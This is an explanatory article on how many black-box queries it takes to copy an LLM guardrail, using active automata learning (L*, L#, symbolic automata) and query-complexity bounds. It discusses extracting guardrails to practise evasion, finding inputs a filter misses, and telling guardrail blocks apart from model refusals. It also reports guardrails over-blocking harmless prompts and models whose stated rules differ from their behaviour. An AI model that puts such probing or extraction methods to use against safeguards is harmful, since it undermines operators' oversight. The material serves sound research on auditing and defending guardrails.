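# How many queries it takes to copy an LLM guardrail: active learning bounds and their limits

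## Guardrails, queries and what it means to copy a policy

A guardrail is one or more components that allow or block the inputs or outputs of a large language model (LLM). Companies that build chatbots and other products on LLMs use guardrails to stop, among other things, requests for help with weapons, leaks of personal data and mentions of a competitor's products. Operators rarely publish the exact rules, but anyone with access to the product can send an input and see whether it gets through. Someone who sends enough inputs can try to rebuild the rule from the answers. Working out how many inputs this takes is a problem in the theory of learning from queries, which the computer scientist Dana Angluin began in the 1980s. The number depends heavily on how much each answer reveals and on what counts as a successful copy.

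### Kinds of guardrail and what an outsider sees

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety measures. It describes a guardrail as a function that takes a piece of content and returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", a stock apology replaces the model's answer. The content may be the user's prompt, the model's internal state while it produces an answer, or the finished answer. A guardrail can decide using fixed rules, a trained classifier, a statistical test or another LLM.

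The simplest guardrails are fixed rules. Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running language models, lets an operator list up to 10,000 words or short phrases and blocks any prompt or answer that contains an exact match, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. AWS also supplies a profanity list that it keeps updating, so part of the rule can change without any action by the operator. For strings with a fixed format but varying content, such as account numbers, operators can write regular expressions (formal descriptions of string patterns), which AWS offers alongside a machine-learned detector of personal information. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes one check on the prompt and another on the answer, either of which can block the exchange and return a message the operator has chosen. The outsider learns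 only whether a block occurred, which is one bit. The message doesn't show which list entry matched or, if the operator uses the same wording for both checks, whether the match was in the prompt or the answer.

A trained classifier produces a number, and other code turns the number into a decision. The service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide returns an overall flag, a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories of harm, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, so the full guardrail is the classifier plus any thresholds the developer adds. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests an application that blocks prompts with high scores, admits those with low scores, and lets the model answer the ones in between but runs a second check on the answer. An outsider who calls the classifier directly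 sees every score to many decimal places, while one who uses the finished application may see only that a message did not go through.

The third kind uses a language model as the judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes a written policy and the content to classify, then outputs a verdict and its reasoning. The operator can change the rule by editing the policy text, without retraining the model. The reasoning would be very useful to anyone copying the rule, but OpenAI tells developers on its *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page not to expose it to general users.

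The main model can also refuse by itself, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. These refusals look like any other text and vary in wording. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms of refusal that a developer using its Claude models can receive: a machine-readable marker when a safety classifier steps in, an error code when the input fails validation, and ordinary prose when the model itself declines. The marker normally comes with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that the category can be empty, that the wording of the explanation is not stable, and that a developer can have a different Claude model answer a declined request. The developer can see this handover, but a user of the application may just receive an answer.

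Most products combine several of these layers, so a refusal does not identify its source. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that an operator can easily separate the guardrail's blocks from the model's refusals by counting exact copies of the stock message. An outsider who doesn't know the message sees only the total number of refusals. But outsiders can still tell the two apart using other signals. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, did so on unseen prompts using response times, wording and network signals, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 98%. Anyone who copies a guardrail without separating the two will also copy the model's own refusal habits.

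### The stated policy and the implemented rule

The stated policy is the set of rules the operator wrote down or intended. The implemented rule is what the guardrail does on each input, including its mistakes. The two can differ even when the guardrail is just a word list. An operator who lists a rival's product name probably wants to block all discussion of the rival, but the filter blocks only the exact name.

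With a trained classifier, the gap comes from the way it learns. As OpenAI explains, people label thousands of examples under a written policy, and training fits the classifier to the labels. The policy text never enters the classifier, which learns only the regularities in the examples. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives both the written definitions and the measured performance. For the category "illicit", which covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve is 0.747, where 1 would mean that some threshold separates every violating text from every harmless one. The figures range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, and date from the model's release in September 2024.

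Giving the judge the policy text narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model reached F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two labelled datasets, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Misreading the policy doesn't explain all of the shortfall, though, because for the second dataset OpenAI used a short policy adapted from its own rules, which may not match those the labellers followed.

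Some of the mistakes are blocks that no policy requires. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which a guardrail may block because of the word "bomb". That paper's guardrail wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that contains many such prompts.

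A model's account of its own rules is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models for their rules on 45 categories of harm and compared the answers with 47,496 observations of behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B's stated rules were to refuse without exception in 36 categories, but its behaviour matched those rules on only about 21% of test items, averaged over the categories. The most consistent model, o4-mini, scored 80% overall but gave no testable rule for 13 categories. One weakness of the study is that DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models tested, also sorted the stated rules into types. All four models are also old by now, but the gaps between their stated rules and their behaviour are large.

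Whether a copy has made an error depends on whether it is judged by the stated policy or by the implemented rule. Suppose that a guardrail blocks the question about the school test and the copy allows it. The copy is right under the stated policy, and the guardrail is wrong, but under the implemented rule the copy has made a mistake. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, make the same distinction for machine-learning models in general. A copy made for accuracy should give correct answers, while one made for fidelity should repeat the original's errors. Queries are better suited to fidelity because every answer comes from the implemented rule. They provide information about the stated policy only to the extent that the guardrail follows it.

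### Queries and concept classes

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) set out the basic vocabulary. A learner tries to identify an unknown set within a universe of possible inputs by asking questions. For a guardrail, the universe is everything a user could send, and the unknown set is everything the guardrail blocks. The rule the learner is trying to copy is the target, and the copy it builds from the answers is the surrogate.

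For example, a filter might read strings of the letters a, b and c and block every string containing "ab". It would block "cab" and "abba", and allow "ba", "acb" and the empty string.

In a membership query, the learner submits one input and finds out whether the target blocks it, as an ordinary chatbot user can. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a whole hypothesis about the rule and either gets confirmation that it is right or receives a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. For example, a learner might find that the filter blocks "ab" but allows each letter alone, and guess that it blocks any string containing both letters. An equivalence query on that guess could return "ba", which the hypothesis blocks and the filter allows. It could also return "acb", or some string a thousand letters long. Angluin requires a learning method to succeed whichever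 counterexample comes back. No ordinary chatbot interface answers equivalence queries, so a learner who needs them has to find a replacement.

The learner must also assume that the target belongs to some set of rules, called the concept class (Angluin's term is "hypothesis space"). Without such an assumption, no finite number of membership queries could identify the target, because the filter might block every string containing "ab" except one very long string that nobody has tried. The example filter belongs to the class of rules that a finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads its input one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. For this filter, it only has to track whether "ab" has appeared and, if not, whether the last letter was an "a". Angluin's L* algorithm can learn any rule in this class exactly.

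Query complexity is the number of queries a learner needs in the worst case, which is the hardest target in the concept class. A particular guardrail may take far fewer queries to copy. Query complexity doesn't measure computing time, so a method that needs few queries may still take impossibly long to choose them.

### Three goals for a learner

The strictest goal is exact identification, where the surrogate agrees with the target on every possible input. In Angluin's version, the learner gets one final guess, which must be correct. The surrogate can work differently inside, so any program that blocks exactly the strings containing "ab" is an exact copy of the example filter. Jagielski and colleagues call this functionally equivalent extraction and treat it as the hardest goal achievable from inputs and outputs alone.

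A looser goal, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, allows a few mistakes. It needs a probability distribution D over inputs, for example the prompts that real users send. The distance between surrogate S and target T is the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from D:

d(S, T) = Pr[S(x) ≠ T(x)], with x drawn from D.

The learner succeeds if d(S, T) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the tolerated rate of disagreement, and δ allows for an unlucky sample of inputs. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner must produce a surrogate that agrees with the target on at least 95% of inputs in at least 99% of attempts. Theorists call this probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning.

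Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a named distribution, on which surrogate and target agree, so it equals 1 − d(S, T). It depends heavily on the distribution. Among the nine strings of two letters, only "ab" triggers the example filter, so a useless surrogate that blocks nothing has a fidelity of 89%. Among the 59,049 strings of ten letters, 41,338 contain "ab", and the same surrogate's fidelity is 30%. Most traffic to real guardrails is harmless. If a guardrail blocks 1% of its traffic, a surrogate that allows everything reaches 99% fidelity on that traffic. A fidelity figure therefore means little without knowing which inputs were used and how many of them the target blocked.

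Evading a guardrail requires much less than copying it. The adversary needs only one input that the stated policy forbids but the implemented rule allows. Suppose that c in the example stands for a hyphen, and that the operator also meant to block a and b with a hyphen between them. Then "acb" evades the filter, and the adversary can confirm this with one membership query while learning almost nothing about the rest of the rule. With a real LLM, getting past the guardrail may not be enough. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model also produces harmful content.

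An exact copy of a guardrail makes evasion easier, because an attacker can search the copy for gaps without sending the operator any more queries. But evasion does not require an exact copy, so a proof that copying a guardrail takes an enormous number of queries does not show that evading it also does.

### Who wants a copy

Jagielski and colleagues name two motives for copying a model, theft and reconnaissance, and *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies both to guardrails. In reconnaissance, an attacker uses the surrogate to practise attacks, so it has to match the original near the line between allowed and blocked but may be quite wrong elsewhere. In theft, a competitor wants to save the cost of writing policies and labelling examples, and has no reason to want the original's mistakes.

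Independent auditors do want to capture a guardrail's mistakes, because they are trying to find out whom it silences and whether it does what its operator says. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three guard models on the same sentences and measured their agreement with κ, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. Llama-Guard, whose categories come from Meta's usage policy, reached only 0.34 and 0.30 with the other two. A copy of one guardrail is therefore a poor guide to another, so each has to be audited separately.

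Those three models are public, so auditors can run them as often as they like. Each test of a closed guardrail is a query to its operator, who sets the terms. Anthropic, for example, counts refused requests against a customer's rate limits. It also charges for refusals in three categories, including biology, to hinder large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

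## Learning a finite automaton: the L* algorithm and its query bounds

Theorists know to within a factor of about four how many queries it takes, in the worst case, to exactly copy a rule that a finite automaton can carry out. The simplest guardrails, word lists and formal regular expressions, are rules of this kind. The number of queries grows roughly with the square of the number of states and in proportion to the size of the alphabet, provided the learner can make at least a few equivalence queries. Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, was the first to learn every such rule using a number of queries that grows only polynomially.

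### How answers reveal states

An outsider sees only a filter's verdicts on whole strings, but a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s connects those verdicts to the filter's internal states. Call two strings u and v equivalent if, for every string w, the filter blocks uw exactly when it blocks vw. As Fica and Otop (2025) state the theorem in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, a finite automaton can carry out the filter's rule if and only if this relation sorts all strings into finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton then has one state per class.

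The example filter, which blocks every string containing "ab", has three classes. The empty string and "c" are equivalent because any ending that produces "ab" after one also produces it after the other. The string "a" is in a different class from the empty string because adding "b" to "a" gives "ab", which the filter blocks, while adding "b" to the empty string gives "b", which it allows. The string "ab" is in a third class because the filter already blocks it but allows "a" and the empty string. Every other string is equivalent to one of these three, so the smallest automaton for the filter has three states.

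Two membership queries can prove that two strings lead to different states, if they add the same ending to both strings and get different answers. No finite number of membership queries can prove that two strings lead to the same state, because some longer ending might still separate them. Membership queries can therefore confirm that the states found so far are distinct, but the learner needs an equivalence query to test whether it has found them all.

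Finite automata cannot represent some simple rules. A filter that blocks strings with more a's than b's has to keep a running count, so it has infinitely many equivalence classes. The learner never finishes on such a target, because there is always a longer counterexample, however large the hypothesis (Wissmann 2026, *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*).

### How L* works

Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later improved the way L* handles counterexamples. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* cover their version and show what each query is used for. The learner keeps a list of access strings, each of which leads to a different state, and a list of tests, which are endings that distinguish those states. Both lists start with only the empty string.

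The learner uses the lists to fill in an observation table. The table has a row for each access string and for each access string extended by one symbol, and a column for each test. Each cell records whether the target blocks the row's string followed by the column's test. Filling a cell takes one membership query, unless the same string has already come up.

If an extended string's row matches no access string's row, that string leads to a state the learner hasn't seen, so the learner adds it to the access strings. Once every extended string has a match, the table is closed and the learner can build a hypothesis. Its states are the access strings, and its starting state is the empty string. From access string q, reading the symbol x leads to the access string whose row matches the row of qx. A state blocks if the target blocks its access string.

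The learner then submits the hypothesis in an equivalence query. If the reply is a counterexample w with m symbols, the hypothesis must take a wrong transition somewhere along w. To find it, the learner replaces the first i symbols of w with the access string of the state that the hypothesis has reached by then, and submits the result. When i = 0, the string is still w, so the verdict is the target's verdict on w. When i = m, only an access string is left, and the hypothesis classifies access strings correctly, so the verdict is the opposite. The verdict must flip between two neighbouring values of i, and a binary search finds a flip in about log₂ m queries. The access string just before the flip, extended by the next symbol of w, becomes a new access string, and the rest of w becomes a new test.

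Suppose the hypothesis allows everything and the counterexample is "ccccabcc". The hypothesis has a single state, whose access string is empty, so replacing the first i letters means deleting them. The learner tries the middle first and submits "abcc", which the filter blocks, so the flip comes later. It then submits "cc" and "bcc", which the filter allows, so the flip is at the "a". The new access string is "a" and the new test is "bcc". The search took three queries for eight letters and would take about ten for a thousand. In Angluin's original version, the number of queries grew in proportion to the length of the counterexample (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021, *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*).

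### A complete run

On the example filter, the learner first submits the empty string, "a", "b" and "c". The filter allows all four, so every row matches and the table is closed. The first hypothesis has one state and allows everything. Suppose the first equivalence query returns the shortest counterexample, "ab". The binary search needs the verdict on "b", which the learner already has. The verdict flips at the first letter, so "a" becomes an access string and "b" becomes a test.

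The learner now fills in the second column and adds rows for the extensions of "a". The filter blocks "ab" with or without a further "b". No access string has a row like that, so "ab" becomes the third access string. Its own extensions, "aba", "abb" and "abc", have the same row as "ab", which closes the table:

| String | Verdict on the string alone | Verdict with "b" added | Matching access string |
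|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | allow | allow | (empty) |
| a | allow | block | a |
| ab | block | block | ab |
| b | allow | allow | (empty) |
| c | allow | allow | (empty) |
| aa | allow | block | a |
| ac | allow | allow | (empty) |
| aba | block | block | ab |
| abb | block | block | ab |
| abc | block | block | ab |

In the second hypothesis, "a" leads from the starting state to the second state, while "b" and "c" lead back to the start. From the second state, "a" stays there, "b" leads to the third state and "c" leads back to the start. Nothing leads out of the third state, which is the only one that blocks. This hypothesis is an exact copy of the filter, and the second equivalence query confirms it.

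The table has 20 cells, but three strings occur in it twice. For example, "abb" is both the row "ab" with "b" added and a row of its own. That leaves 17 different strings, so the run took 17 membership queries and two equivalence queries. A learner that reused the verdict on "ab" from the counterexample would need one fewer membership query.

### Where the upper bound comes from

Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the target, k the number of symbols in the alphabet, and m the length of the longest counterexample. The number of membership queries is then at most

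n²(k + 1) + n log₂ m.

The first term is the table's maximum size. The table has at most n access strings, each with k extensions, so it has at most n(k + 1) rows. It has at most n columns, because the learner adds a test only when it also adds a state. The second term counts the binary search queries. Each counterexample produces at least one new state, so there are fewer than n counterexamples, and the search for each takes about log₂ m queries.

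For the example filter, n = 3, k = 3 and m = 2, so the bound is 9 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 39 queries. The run needed fewer than half as many because two tests were enough to separate three states, several strings came up more than once, and the binary search needed no extra queries. The bound grows slowly with the length of the longest counterexample. A counterexample of a million letters would raise the second term only from 3 to about 60.

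Angluin proved that neither kind of query is enough on its own to learn automata with a polynomial number of queries, as Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager (2023) recall in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*. Even with both kinds, no polynomial method exists if equivalence queries return only "yes" or "no" without a counterexample, which Wissmann verified using the proof assistant Agda. For example, if a filter blocks exactly one long string, each answer may rule out just one of exponentially many candidates.

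### L# and redundant queries

Researchers have improved on L* many times since 1987, and the best methods now need on the order of kn² + n log m membership queries. They make at most n − 1 failed equivalence queries before the one that succeeds. One of these methods is L#, which Vaandrager and colleagues built around the fact that a learner can prove that two states differ but not that they are the same.

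L# stores every verdict in a tree of the strings submitted so far. Two strings are "apart" if the tree already contains an ending that separates them. The algorithm keeps a set of known states, all apart from one another, and checks their one-symbol extensions. An extension apart from every known state is a new state. If an extension could still be either of two known states, L# submits the extension followed by an ending that separates those two. The verdict rules out at least one of them. When every extension fits exactly one known state, L# makes an equivalence query.

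On the example filter, this takes 14 different strings instead of 17. The filter blocks "aba", "abb" and "abc", and "ab" is the only known state that blocks, so one verdict is enough to place each string. L* also queries "abab", "abbb" and "abcb" to fill in the second column, which adds no information.

Vaandrager and colleagues designed L# for machines that produce an output after every symbol, whereas a guardrail usually gives one verdict on the whole input. Wissmann's work covers a learner that sees only the last output. For that case the Agda proof gives a bound with exact constants, which counts both kinds of query:

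(k + 1)n(n + 1) + (n + 1)⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1.

With the example's values this comes to 53. The bound grows in the same way as the one for L*, so hiding the intermediate outputs doesn't change the order of the query count. L# needs a definite answer to every query. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) extends it to targets that sometimes answer "don't care", in which case the copy may give either answer.

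In practice, L# often needs far fewer queries than its bound allows. Vaandrager and colleagues tested it on models of bank cards and of the network protocols SSH, TCP and TLS, with up to 66 states. It used between kn and 4kn queries, or about one to four for each combination of state and symbol, while the bound allows about n for each. Kruger and colleagues found a likely reason in a collection of 46 such models. In 23 of them, a single symbol can separate any two states, and in more than two thirds, two symbols are always enough. But the first version of L# failed on a printer controller with 3,410 states and 78 inputs because the tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

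Filters for phrases don't have this property. Consider a filter that reads whole words from a vocabulary of 100,000 and blocks any text containing one particular phrase of ten different words. It has 11 states, one for each number of words matched so far. The shortest ending that separates the state with no words matched from the state with one is the other nine words of the phrase. Each such ending identifies only one state, so L# has to try them one at a time. Almost every combination of state and word takes about ten queries, for a total of roughly ten million, compared with the L* bound of 12.1 million.

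### Why no algorithm can do much better

José Balcázar and colleagues showed in 1997 that every learning algorithm needs at least (k − 1)n²/16 queries in the worst case, in a weighted sum of the two kinds. Kruger and colleagues strengthened this result and simplified the proof. Let M be the number of membership queries and E the number of equivalence queries that fail. For every algorithm, every n ≥ 3 and every k ≥ 2, there is a target for which

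M + (⌈n/2⌉ − 1)E ≥ (k − 1) · ⌊n/2⌋ · (⌈n/2⌉ − 1).

The proof uses a family of machines that differ only in where certain jumps land, and the learner knows everything else about them. The states form a line, and the symbol "a" moves the machine one state along it. The machine cannot leave the last state. It outputs 1 only when it reads "b" in the second-last state, and 0 otherwise. In each state in the first half of the line, every symbol other than "a" makes the machine jump to some state in the second half. There are (k − 1)⌊n/2⌋ jumps, each with ⌈n/2⌉ possible destinations.

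To check whether a jump lands on a particular state, the learner uses a's to reach the start of the jump and then makes the jump. It then adds exactly as many a's as would lead from the suspected state to the second-last one, and finishes with "b". An output of 1 confirms the guess, and an output of 0 rules out only that destination. A single query can't test two jumps, because the first jump puts the machine in the second half of the line, where the other symbols lead to the trap. In the worst case the learner has to rule out every destination but one, which takes ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 queries per jump. A counterexample can also reveal where a jump lands, but only for one jump, so an equivalence query counts as ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 membership queries in the formula. Kruger and colleagues state the theorem for machines with outputs and say that adapting it to automata that accept or reject is straightforward.

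Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is realistic. For a target with 100 states over an alphabet of that size, the first term of the L* bound is 10,000 × 100,001, or about a billion membership queries, and the second term is negligible. The lower bound is 99,999 × 50 × 49, or about 245 million, on a weighted sum of queries in which each equivalence query counts as 49 membership queries. The formula of Balcázar and colleagues gives about 62 million. At ten queries a second, 245 million queries would take about nine months.

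A few equivalence queries hardly change this total. L#, for example, makes at most 99 failed equivalence queries on a 100-state target, and these can replace at most 99 × 49 = 4,851 membership queries. A learner that made no membership queries would need about five million equivalence queries.

The worst case for L# is close to the higher figure. Kruger and colleagues constructed another family of targets, on which L# needs at least (k − 3)n(n − 1) membership queries plus a smaller term that depends on m. With the same n and k, that is about 990 million. The remaining factor-of-four gap is therefore about whether an undiscovered algorithm could use fewer queries. Kruger and colleagues also proved that L#'s query count must depend on the length of the counterexamples, but it is unknown whether this holds for every algorithm. Fica and Otop expect limited gains from better algorithms, because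 the number of possible automata is exponential and the learner needs enough information to single out one.

These totals are large mostly because the alphabet is large. If the same 100-state target read ordinary keyboard characters, with k = 128, the upper bound would be about 1.3 million and the lower bound about 311,000. The hidden-jump machines are also unlike any filter a person would write, because every token does something different in every state, while a typical filter treats nearly all tokens alike.

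### Symbolic automata

For the ten-word phrase filter, the first counterexample has to contain the phrase, because the filter blocks nothing else. L* then uses nearly all of its remaining queries to confirm that 100,000 words have no special effect in each state. A symbolic automaton avoids this by labeling its transitions with conditions instead of single symbols. In the state where three words have matched, one transition might apply if the next word is the fourth word of the phrase, another if it is the first word, and a third if it is any other word. The automaton then has a few dozen transitions instead of 1.1 million.

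*Back in Black* (Argyros, Stais and colleagues, 2016) presented the first algorithm that learns symbolic automata from membership and equivalence queries, and tested it on real web filters. *Learning Symbolic Automata*, by Samuel Drews and Loris D'Antoni, presented a later algorithm, Λ*, which first uses a variant of L* to learn an ordinary automaton over the few symbols it has seen so far. It then generalises from those symbols to conditions that cover the whole alphabet. Suppose the symbols are numbers, and 2, 7 and 10 lead to one state while 5 leads to another. The algorithm might then send 5 and 6 to the second state and every other number to the first. If 6 actually belongs with 7, an equivalence query can reveal the mistake, and the algorithm adds 6 to its sample.

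Irie, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata*, worked out what this costs for symbolic machines with outputs. Their bound doesn't contain the size of the alphabet, which may even be infinite. It depends instead on the number s of "essential characters", the symbols that the learner must see before its generalisations come out right. The algorithm makes at most n + s equivalence queries, and its membership queries number at most

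(s + m + 1)n² + (2m + s + 1)sn + ms².

Suppose the phrase filter has 12 essential words (the ten in the phrase and two others) and no counterexample is longer than 20 words. The bound is then about 14,000 membership queries and 23 equivalence queries, compared with 12.1 million membership queries for L*.

The advantage disappears when many symbols matter. If each position in the phrase accepted any of a hundred alternatives, the filter would still have 11 states but about 1,000 essential words. The bound would rise to about 32 million, above the bound for L*. Actual runs can use fewer queries than the bound allows. In Irie and colleagues' two practical tests, on a helicopter controller and a gearbox, they used about half as many membership queries. On random machines with 80 states and 40 essential characters, runs averaged about 128,000 membership queries and 40 equivalence queries.

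Symbolic learning also relies more heavily on equivalence queries. L* tries every symbol, while Λ* and its successors mostly use counterexamples to find which symbols matter. Irie and colleagues prove that their algorithm can need at least n + s equivalence queries on some targets with 2n states and s essential characters, if each reply is the first counterexample in alphabetical order. Their experiments made learning easier because the program that answered equivalence queries had access to the target and built counterexamples only from essential characters. Someone who can only submit prompts has no such program, and may have to try thousands of tokens to find the few that matter.

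The conditions on the transitions must themselves be easy to learn. *Symbolic Model Learning* (Argyros, 2019) describes an algorithm called MAT*, which learns each condition with a separate method suited to that kind of condition. According to *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021), MAT* is efficient exactly when it meets two requirements: a polynomial number of membership and equivalence queries is enough to learn a single condition, and joining several conditions with "or" doesn't make them exponentially longer. The same paper proves that the first requirement applies to every algorithm. A filter that reads one symbol and blocks it under some condition is already a symbolic automaton, so learning such automata can't be easier than learning the conditions.

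Conditions that match only the listed tokens, or every token except those listed, meet both requirements. The number of queries can still grow with the length of the list, for example when a filter blocks an arbitrary set of 20,000 product names.

Learners can also save queries by using what they already know about the target. Fica and Otop let the learner supply rules stating that certain strings always get the same verdict. Given a rule that nothing added after "ab" changes the example filter's verdict, the learner could work out the answers for six of the 17 strings in the L* run and submit only the other 11. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) adapts L# for systems in which most inputs produce a recognisable error. Limited knowledge of which inputs avoid the error made learning about ten times faster, and detailed knowledge made it faster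 by several orders of magnitude.

These savings depend on the knowledge being right. Fica and Otop warn that a false rule can prevent the learner from ever finding the target. If the example filter's operator had made an exception for the exact string "abc", a learner that trusted the rule about "ab" would wrongly record "abc" as blocked without submitting it.

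## How many queries other rules need: counting, certificates and hidden exceptions

Many guardrails do not work like finite automata, so it is useful to know how many queries a learner needs for an arbitrary concept class. The number of rules in the class gives a rough estimate, which is nearly right for some classes and far too low for others. Its accuracy depends largely on whether the learner can always find a query that rules out many candidates, whatever the answer.

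### Counting the candidates

Each membership query returns one bit, which rules out either the remaining rules that block the input or those that allow it. In the worst case, the larger group remains. At least |C|/2^q of the rules in a class C are then left after q queries, so exact identification takes at least log₂|C| queries. Some classes come close to this minimum. For example, if a filter blocks messages above some length and there are 1,000 possible limits, binary search finds the limit in ten queries.

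Suppose a filter blocks any message containing one of ten secret words from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are about 2^144 possible lists of ten words, so the learner needs at least 145 queries. It can get close to that by testing many words in one message. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) traces this idea to Robert Dorfman, who suggested in 1943 that the US authorities pool soldiers' blood samples to find the few with syphilis. The learner submits half the vocabulary as one message, finds out whether that half contains a blocked word, and keeps halving a group that does. This finds one word in at most 17 queries and all ten in at most 170, while testing each word separately could take nearly 100,000. But some of the messages have to hold tens of thousands of words.

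For other classes, counting gives too low an estimate. For 100-state automata over 100,000 tokens, it gives about 66 million membership queries, roughly a quarter of the lower bound that Kruger and colleagues proved.

The counting bound does not apply to equivalence queries, because a counterexample can carry much more than one bit. Angluin describes a strategy called majority vote, which needs at most ⌈log₂|C|⌉ equivalence queries. The learner keeps a list of every rule that fits the answers so far. Its hypothesis blocks an input exactly when more than half of those rules block it. If the hypothesis is wrong, at least half of the listed rules are also wrong on the counterexample, and the learner deletes them. A class of a million rules therefore takes at most 20 equivalence queries.

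The strategy works only if the learner is allowed to propose any set of inputs, because the majority hypothesis may not belong to the class. For most classes, the list is also far too long for a computer to store.

### Secret strings and hidden exceptions

The counting bound is loosest when each query can rule out only one candidate. Suppose that a filter blocks exactly one string of n bits and the learner has to find it. Angluin imagines an adversary who doesn't choose the string in advance and answers "allowed" to each query while at least two candidates remain. Any untried string could still be the target, so the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries to eliminate all but one. For n = 20 this is 1,048,575, while the counting bound is 20. Equivalence queries don't help if each hypothesis must also be a single string, because the adversary can return that string as the counterexample.

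A filter with a secret trigger phrase has the same problem. Ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10^50 phrases, but the counting bound is only 167 queries. If the filter blocks only the exact phrase, the learner may need 10^50 − 1 queries. If it blocks any text containing the phrase, a million-word query can test almost a million phrases at once, but the learner would still need around 10^44 queries. L* and L# need only about ten million queries for such a filter because their first counterexample contains the phrase.

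The exception could also be a single input that the filter handles differently from everything around it. Suppose the learner already knows the general rule and wants to find out whether the filter has such an exception. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) analyses a class of this kind, with one rule that has no exceptions and one further rule for each possible exception. If there are N inputs and no exception, the learner must submit all N to be certain. Even someone who knows the filter perfectly can't choose a smaller set that would be enough, because any input they leave out could be the exception. But if the learner knows there is exactly one exception, a single well-chosen example reveals it.

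A similar problem arises when inputs lie on a continuous scale. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares rules that apply above a threshold with rules that apply only within an interval. A learner needs on the order of log(1/ε) queries to approximate a threshold with error rate ε, but can need on the order of 1/ε for an interval, because the interval may be narrow and could be anywhere. Writing new inputs, instead of choosing from a fixed collection of messages, doesn't improve this rate for intervals, but for a linear rule on two features it reduces the number of queries from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

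Exact copying is much harder here than approximate copying. Angluin shows that, for single secret strings, a probably approximately correct copy can be learned from a number of random labelled examples proportional to n. If the secret string is common in the distribution, it will probably appear in the sample, and if it is rare, missing it lowers fidelity only slightly. A surrogate can therefore agree with a guardrail on almost all ordinary traffic and still lack its trigger phrase.

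Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues turn this intuition into a general test in *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*. They call a query good if every possible answer rules out at least a certain fraction of the remaining candidate rules. If the learner knows a limit on the target's size, polynomially many queries are enough exactly when every set of two or more candidates has a good query, with a fraction that shrinks only polynomially. When each candidate blocks a single secret string, the answer "allowed" rules out just one candidate in 2ⁿ, so no membership query is good.

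### Teaching dimension and Hegedűs's bounds

Goldman and Kearns use the teaching dimension to measure how hard a class of rules is to teach. A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled inputs that fits that rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for the hardest rule in the class. It is a lower bound on the number of membership queries, because a learner must have collected a teaching set to identify the target.

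This lower bound can be very weak. Each single-string rule has a teaching set of size one, the secret string labelled "blocked", but finding that string can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries because a learner, unlike a teacher, doesn't know which input to choose.

The computer scientist Tibor Hegedűs fixed this in 1995 by also considering patterns of answers that no rule in the class would produce. Take any labelling of all the inputs as blocked or allowed, whether or not it belongs to the class. A specifying set for the labelling is a set of inputs on which at most one rule in the class agrees with it. The extended teaching dimension, ETD(C), is the smallest number k such that every labelling has a specifying set of at most k inputs. If MQ(C) is the number of membership queries needed in the worst case, Hegedűs's bounds, as lecture notes from the University of Washington give them, are

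ETD(C) ≤ MQ(C) ≤ ETD(C) · ⌈log₂|C|⌉.

For the lower bound, an adversary picks the labelling hardest to specify and answers every query according to it. Until the learner has made ETD(C) queries, at least two rules still fit the answers.

The upper bound comes from a version of majority vote that uses only membership queries. In each round, the learner labels every input by majority vote of the remaining rules, finds a specifying set for that labelling, and queries the inputs in the set. If an answer goes against the majority, it rules out at least half of the remaining rules. If every answer agrees with the majority, at most one rule is left. Each round takes at most ETD(C) queries, and there are at most ⌈log₂|C|⌉ rounds.

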